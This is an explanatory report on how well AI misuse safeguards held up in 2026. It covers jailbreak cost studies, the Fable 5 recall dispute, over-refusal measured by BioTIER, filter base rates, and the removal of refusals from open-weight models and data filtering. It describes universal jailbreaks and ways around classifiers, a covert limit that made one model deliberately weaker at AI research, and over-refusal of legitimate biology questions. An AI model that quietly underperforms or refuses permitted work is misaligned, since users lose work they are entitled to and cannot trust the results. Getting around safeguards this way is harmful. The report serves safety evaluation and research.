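SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra come close to the opposite experiment, in which effort changes and capability stays about the same. With OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one biological test, whereas the older GPT-6 Astra had refused them more readily under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

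A model's refusals can also change without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts. Most results were stable between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change was a drop in over-refusal and doesn't measure resistance to attack.

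To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need several models of different strength with the same safety training, and would have to attack each one without external classifiers, first with one fixed attacker and then with stronger ones. None of the studies above does this. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their targets standard safety training, but judged it too expensive and unlike what companies do. They also note that developers don't publish how much computing they use for safety training, so nobody outside the companies can adjust for it.

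The comparisons within the Claude 4.5 and Llama families suggest that more capable models resist misuse somewhat better when safety training is similar. The size of that benefit is unknown, and the results for Fable 5.1 and the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that changes between one model and the next can easily outweigh it.

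## How well restrictions hold on hosted systems, and what they cost legitimate users

The developer of a hosted model can add classifiers, account monitoring and vetting to the model's learned refusals. An attacker has to get past all of these, so testers try to measure how much time or money that takes. Legitimate users also trigger these restrictions by accident, and some of the strongest protections on the market in 2026 blocked a great deal of harmless work.

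### How long experts need

AISI's experts used a publicly known weakness to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes. For another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a newly developed attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

AISI does not name the two systems, so part of the difference may come from their developers rather than from six months of progress. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. AISI also chose one of the most heavily defended subjects. Even within a single subject, it saw some harmful requests answered without a jailbreak.

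AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An attacker who takes the time to jailbreak a system therefore loses little accuracy.

The seven hours of work also need to be done only once, since other people can reuse the jailbreak until the developer learns of it and responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to report it. The main advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can repair it for everyone at once, but this helps less if the developer doesn't receive the reports.

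### What a universal jailbreak costs

In a July 2026 FAR.AI study, Timm and colleagues compared the flagship models of four companies, measuring the cost of jailbreaking in money rather than hours. They tested 1,500 combinations of 67 jailbreak building blocks, which came mostly from public sources. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on a few requests and dropped the combinations that failed.

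| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. A skilled attacker would therefore probably pay much less than the prices in the table. But against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert did no better than chance.

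The $14,000 figure for those two models is a statistical lower bound that Timm and colleagues calculated from their failed attempts. Nobody broke either model for that amount. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, as many as about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations could still work. The researchers estimated the cost of finding a working combination, if one exists.

The low prices also need careful reading. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 as working in every field tested. In the full results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field. Jailbreaking Grok cost least in cybersecurity, at $24. The expert's combinations produced no jailbreak that counted as universal in biology, so someone using these attacks could not have bought help with a virus at either price.

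Protection can also change unevenly from one version to the next, as it did with Grok. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields. According to Timm and colleagues, the most robust safeguards they tested seem to come from more than a year of work on layered defences. They also say that developers could close the gaps in the less well protected models with methods that competitors have already published and used. This supports the view that protection depends mostly on the developer's effort.

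### What the prices leave out

Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and excluded adaptive ones, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on the model's responses. Adaptive attacks require more resources, but they can succeed against well-defended models where fixed ones stop making progress. AISI's experts were free to develop new attacks against each system, which may explain why they broke every system they tested while FAR.AI failed to break two.

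The test also covered only conversations. The models had no tools and did not carry out any attacks, although cyber capability has grown fastest in agents. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, or whether they would have helped an attacker more than other sources would. The prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating an attacker's total costs.

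Mistakes by the automatic grader probably made the counts too low. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and about a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% required to count as universal. The absence of universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the same grader found ten in Grok 4.3.

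AISI reports its results in hours, FAR.AI in dollars, and Gray Swan in success rates per attempt, and these measures can't be converted into one another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds that developers and governments have no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them between models. The lack of a standard became a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was.

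### One model under two sets of restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 at the same price per token. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The classifiers also screened for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

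Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is less disruptive to users than refusing them, because users still get an answer from a capable model. It also lets the developer set the classifiers very cautiously. Anthropic executive Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

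Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside tester found that the model complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when they were combined with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used them widely.

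Anthropic began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, because catching attackers requires records. It promised not to train models on the data, but some companies choose a provider partly because it keeps no data. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible businesses return to zero data retention while it prepared a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud.

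According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. It withdrew the policy a day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A covert limit is worse for legitimate users than an open one, because users who don't know that a weaker model has answered may trust a poor result instead of looking for another tool.

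### The recall and the disputed jailbreak

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

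The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, so outsiders have to reconstruct the reasoning. The case for the directive starts with the Center for AI Safety's point in *AISN #76* that the safeguards should have blocked this type of use. Anthropic had held back a model of this strength for two months because it lacked adequate safeguards, and outsiders got past the safeguards within three days of the release. A government that learned this could not immediately tell how much further the same method would go, and waiting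 to find out might have left a powerful cyber tool open to foreign attackers.

Anthropic interpreted the same evidence very differently. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this reading, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer.

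Anthropic also explained why a safeguard might block something harmless. Its classifiers have a safety margin of probably innocent requests that they block anyway, so that if they slightly misjudge a request and let it through, it is still unlikely to be dangerous. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. It placed the Amazon bypass inside the margin and described the work as routine defence. It distinguished such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

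Both readings can be true, because the safeguard let through something Anthropic had built it to stop, but the people who got through gained no uplift. The two sides disagreed about which of these facts should decide whether a model stays on sale. Anthropic warned that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. AISI had found far broader jailbreaks in every system it tested, which supports the premise of that warning.

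Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it can't show what the same bypass would have produced on harder software. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the technique was narrow. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this too comes from Anthropic's account.

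### The return, and a moving boundary

The government allowed some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix therefore inconvenienced programmers, although Anthropic said the gap it closed had given attackers nothing new.

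Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. The Center for AI Safety also reports that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the norm.

Anthropic then proposed scoring jailbreaks by four criteria:

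- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain the technique

Anthropic published a draft rating system for jailbreaks and asked for criticism. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a similar system from the Frontier Model Forum. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. The scheme would have settled the June dispute largely in Anthropic's favour, because a safeguard's failure does not count as serious in itself under any of the criteria. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure danger to the public, but a regulator might also want to know how often a company's safeguards fail to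 work as the company claims.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that anyone may now use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, the activity at the centre of the June dispute, but not to write exploits for them. The new cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in the company's coding product. Some of that drop comes from permitting more uses, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifiers have become at telling attackers from defenders.

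### A safeguard lost between versions

A new model can also lose protection that its predecessor had, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra temporarily did before its release. SecureBio noticed the loss in a test where an agent is asked to evade the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's classifiers switched off, the first version of Astra refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused 100%.

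SecureBio reported this on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI restored the refusals to 100% within a week. The public release followed on 17 November.

The drop in refusals did not come with a large gain in ability. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the test, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one, then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio considered this only a partial protection, since the advice could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

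Ordinary users would not have noticed any of this, because every version with the full safeguards refused the whole test. Layered protection should work this way, but a test of the finished product alone would have missed the loss of refusals. SecureBio, an outside tester, found it because OpenAI let it switch off one layer and examine the next. The result comes from one test and does not show why the refusals disappeared.

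### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on all the tests above. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores models on both refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 biology prompts, 398 of them hazardous and 144 harmless. BioTIER-refuse is the share of hazardous prompts that a model declines, and BioTIER-permit is the share of harmless prompts that it answers. Both scores are averages over ten runs of each prompt.

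Of the 398 hazardous prompts, the researchers want models to refuse 249 for practically everyone, because they concern matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens. The other 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and the researchers think verified scientists should get answers to them. A model that refuses almost all 398 gets a nearly perfect first score, but a working virologist might need to ask many of the questions it refuses.

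Across 52 models, the first score ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The second was above 98% for most models, with Anthropic's most heavily protected models the main exceptions. SecureBio, whose staff wrote the test, has since tracked newer models in its regular BioTIER runs.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
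| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |

Opus 5.5 answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts in November than it had a week earlier, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. Anthropic had evidently been blocking many questions without improving safety, at least on these prompts. The improvement came from changes to the external blocks, so the company did not need to release a new model.

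The comparison with Grok gives a rough idea of how many more harmless prompts go unanswered in exchange for the last few points of protection. In November, Opus 5.5 refused about 40 more of the hazardous prompts than Grok 4.7 had in early October, but it also answered about 60 fewer of the harmless ones. A better classifier might give the same protection while blocking fewer harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July, while it answered almost as many harmless prompts as before. This suggests that a developer starting from weak safeguards can improve them with little effect on legitimate users.

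These scores overstate how much over-refusal affects everyday use. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, with questions about virology, biosafety and bioweapons in general, and Anthropic's models over-refused mostly on those. Opus 5.5 is unlikely to refuse a question about photosynthesis. The first score can make restrictions look stronger than they are, because the prompts are plain requests with no jailbreaks. A model could score well and still fail against an attack that takes little effort.

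One developer's caution also gives the public only limited protection. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading hosted models in July, about 60% of the hazardous prompts got an answer from at least one model. None of those answers came from Opus 4.8. Its strict safeguards burdened its users, yet anyone it refused could often get an answer from a competitor.

### Who pays for caution in biology

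A company can choose which users its restrictions burden. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Blocking those questions let programmers and office workers use the model sooner but left people with biology questions with the older one.

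In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. The number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Students, clinicians, and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company admitted that Fable was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

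The remaining cases are difficult because legitimate work can require the dangerous step. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A scientist's request may be identical to a poisoner's, in which case a classifier that checks only the request can't tell them apart. As a result, the people who could do the most good with the model's biological ability are the last to get access to it.

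### Why most flagged requests are innocent

When hostile requests are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 100,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 legitimate requests, or about 1,000 for each hostile one it catches.

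In general, if b is the share of requests that are hostile, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged requests that are hostile = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With the figures above, this comes to about 0.1%. Changing one figure at a time shows what matters.

| Invented filter | Hostile requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged for each hostile one |
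|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| Catches every attack | 100% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 99% | 0.1% | about 100 |
| A twentieth of the false alarms | 99% | 0.05% | about 50 |

Catching the last 1% of attacks hardly changes the ratio of false alarms to caught attacks, because there are so few attacks. Only reducing false alarms improves it much. Cunningham and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for Anthropic's newest design. If attacks were as rare as in this example, even a filter with that rate would flag about 50 legitimate requests for each hostile one. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100,000.

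A developer therefore can't treat a single flag as evidence of guilt. Closing every flagged account would punish about a thousand innocent users for each attacker at the starting point. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes more sense, because a mistake then only lowers the quality of the user's answer. A developer can also use flags to decide which accounts to examine further. If a second check made independent mistakes at the same rates, it would cut the number of innocent users flagged per attacker from about 1,000 to about 10 while still catching 98% of attacks. The real gain would be smaller, because both checks may flag the same legitimate requests, such as a vaccine researcher's questions.

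The ratio also depends heavily on the subject. If one request in 1,000 about enhancing viruses were hostile, the original filter would flag only about ten legitimate requests on that subject for each hostile one. A narrow classifier can therefore be strict and still flag a tolerable number of legitimate requests, while a classifier that is equally strict across all of biology mostly flags legitimate users.

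### What vetting changes

Trusted access reduces false alarms by separating out the users who trigger most of them. Suppose professional biologists and security specialists send 70% of the 100,000 wrongly flagged requests in the example, and the developer vets these users and moves them to a less restricted version. About 30,000 false alarms remain, or 300 for each attack caught. The filter's accuracy is unchanged, but it no longer has to distinguish vetted virologists from terrorists by their wording.

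Anthropic offers two vetted-access programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, but the cyber safeguards stay on, which limits how useful a stolen account would be. When Fable 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so equally qualified scientists abroad were still using the more restricted version. Vetting reduces the overall burden on legitimate users, but the rest falls mostly on those who can't yet apply or can't easily prove who they are.

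Vetting also creates a risk that approved accounts will be stolen or misused, and this risk grows with the size of the programme. If 10,000 people hold approved accounts and one in a thousand is stolen or misused by its owner each year, that is about ten accounts a year. Whoever controls one of these accounts needs no jailbreak for the work it covers. Stealing a password could well be cheaper for an attacker than searching for a jailbreak, which might cost more than $14,000. Fraudulent applications are another risk, since people who distil models on an industrial scale already run thousands of fake accounts.

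The loss of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals matters most if a developer switches off the classifiers for approved biologists, because the model's own refusals are then the only safeguard against someone who steals a biologist's access. The first version that SecureBio tested would have refused about one in fifty requests for help with evading DNA screening.

Refusals broad enough to stop everyone who steals an account would also stop the biologists the programme exists to help. Marshall and colleagues propose instead that the model answer verified researchers' questions about dual-use research but still refuse the narrow set of topics with the greatest potential for catastrophe. Specialists who need those topics to test safeguards would go through further vetting. Someone who stole a virologist's account could then learn a good deal about engineering viruses, but would get no help with obtaining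 a dangerous pathogen or slipping an order past a DNA manufacturer.

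## What remains of restrictions when model weights are public

Most of the safeguards on a hosted model stop working once its weights are public, because users can run it without the safety classifier and train away the refusals. Monitoring and vetting also fail, since no company sees the requests and anyone approved to download the weights can share them. An attacker can't simply remove a gap in the model's knowledge, so much of the research on open-weight models is about how to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model and how long it stays out.

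Legal and administrative limits don't replace the missing safeguards, according to a review by Henderson and colleagues. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model from scratch, but they do little to stop someone from adapting a finished one. People could already do that on ordinary hardware in 2023. A licence that forbids harmful uses works only if somebody identifies the offender and a court with jurisdiction will act. Meta gave the first version of its Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but the weights leaked onto a file-sharing network.

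### A civilian model in military research

A later Llama model was repurposed from civil to military use, the older sense of dual use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They intended it to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to military decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised but had no means of stopping it.

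ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence can't bind a foreign army, but much weaker evidence that the army gained anything. The researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern model's training data. Chinese companies were also publishing capable models by then, so ChatBIT's makers could have started from one of those. Within days of the report, Meta changed its policy to let US defence agencies and contractors use Llama, but no policy change could have stopped the Chinese researchers from using it.

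### The safety gap by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much harmful assistance refusals prevented in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after removing its refusals. The tests included 283 harmful requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

The table gives the biology results for the only removal method the researchers applied to every model. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates using the formula accuracy × compliance, and the gap is calculated before rounding.

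| Model (parameters) | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Effective dangerous capability as released | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
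| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. Safety training had taught the models to withhold knowledge they still had. Anyone who tested only the released version of the largest Llama model would have found it about as safe as the 3-billion-parameter one.

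The gap widens with size in both families, but unevenly and for different reasons. In Llama, it narrows at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of harmful requests as released. From the smallest Llama to the largest, accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after removal by about 1.4, so an attacker's score roughly doubled. Scores after removal also rose in chemistry, from about 0.22 to 0.64, and in cybersecurity, from about 0.21 to 0.54.

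In Qwen, the gap between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed widens from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and more than half of that increase comes from the larger model being better at refusing. The two smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests before any safeguards were removed, so there was little to remove. A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows little or that it has hardly any safeguards. Once the weights are public, the score after removal is a better guide to the danger than the gap.

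Removing the restrictions also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary work. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest Llama's quality score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest lost only 5 points. Another removal method caused almost no loss. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations also weakened refusals, so someone who only wants to customise a model may accidentally publish a less protected copy.

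Both families date from 2024 and had only ordinary safety training, so the results don't cover models built to resist tampering. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions also inflates the accuracy figures. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the same test, so the smallest Llama's 57% reflects less knowledge than it seems to.

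### Training a model to resist retraining

If further training can undo a safeguard, a developer might try to build a model that is hard to retrain for harm. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name "self-destructing models". Throughout training, their algorithm repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a forbidden task, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning works poorly while the model stays good at a permitted task.

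One method of restricting a model simulates an attacker's attempts to retrain it. In a test on a small language model that was allowed to infer people's professions from text but not their gender, this method largely prevented later retraining to infer gender and did not harm the model's ability to infer professions. A simpler method, which made the model worse at inferring gender without simulating the attacker's training, did little to make retraining harder for an attacker.

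In 2024 another group extended the approach to hazardous knowledge in large language models, with a method called tamper-resistant training. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, two later studies found that the method struggled to withstand fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues add that small differences in how testers set up the retraining could determine whether such a safeguard survived. This is a general problem with training against simulated attackers, because a real attacker can do something the simulation left out. By 2025, the techniques researchers applied to finished models typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

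### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested whether a model would be harder to retrain if it had never learned the hazardous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on data with nothing removed. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about virology and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with hazardous knowledge.

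The filter used a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. It flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong version deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage with more specialised text. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

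To measure what the models had learned, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that never showed the options together, and the filtered models scored at about chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

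The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They caution that deleting so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. The models were also weak, since training stopped once the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the original biology test.

The filtered models then went through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They resisted relearning the material for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking.

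The filter offered no protection when the model received the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking did prevent models from answering well in this setting, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood testers who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

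The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. Experts can, but a beginner may need the model to explain the paper. A filtered model's ability to use sensitive papers it is given is a weakness, but it could even be useful on a hosted service, where a provider could publish one filtered model and connect it to a library of such papers only for users it trusts.

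They also tried teaching the models false biology in place of the facts. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Those steps used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the real barrier. The public biology, chemistry and cyber test and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would take more expertise to assemble.

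### Finer filters and active suppression

If a long article about farming contains two sentences on a disease, a filter that deletes whole documents from the training data must either keep those sentences or lose the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

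The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, while their results in other sciences and the humanities barely changed. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using filtering on much larger systems. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, contrary to a common worry that filtering makes refusal harder to teach.

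Even when filtering has a large effect at release, the model may not stay ignorant. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again using medicine, counted how many tokens of medical text a filtered model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. They also tried a stronger treatment, in which they followed every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered data with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. These are their results for models with about a billion parameters.

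| Treatment | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Medical documents removed, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Medical tokens removed | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Medical documents removed, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model, and the factor grew with model size to 20. But the 2.09 million tokens the attacker needed are only 0.01% of the model's original training data, or perhaps the text of a few hundred research papers. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though much less than at medicine.

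These numbers look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once their model predicted medical text well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed billion-parameter model caught up on medical text well before the retraining ended, but at the end it was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

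Other researchers train a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small group of its parameters, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that this produces two models from one training run: a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, learned from genomes across all forms of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The exclusion worked as intended at release. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how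 well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. The team published the weights, code and training data.

Two groups then tested whether further training would restore the ability. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 viral genomes. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although that virus was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so for this task, at least, an attacker would have been better off using that tool. On other viruses absent from its training data, the retrained model did no better, statistically, than a version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria.

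Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that how well retraining restored abilities filtered out of Evo 2 depended on how closely related the viruses were. When they retrained the model on all but one species in a group of close relatives, it learned to predict the missing species within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single chip. Retraining helped much less across more distant relatives, and in one of two cases it produced no significant gain after 2,000 steps. The researchers also tested predictions of how mutations affect human viruses. About 29 chip-hours of retraining raised the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still low but approached the score of a model trained without the filter.

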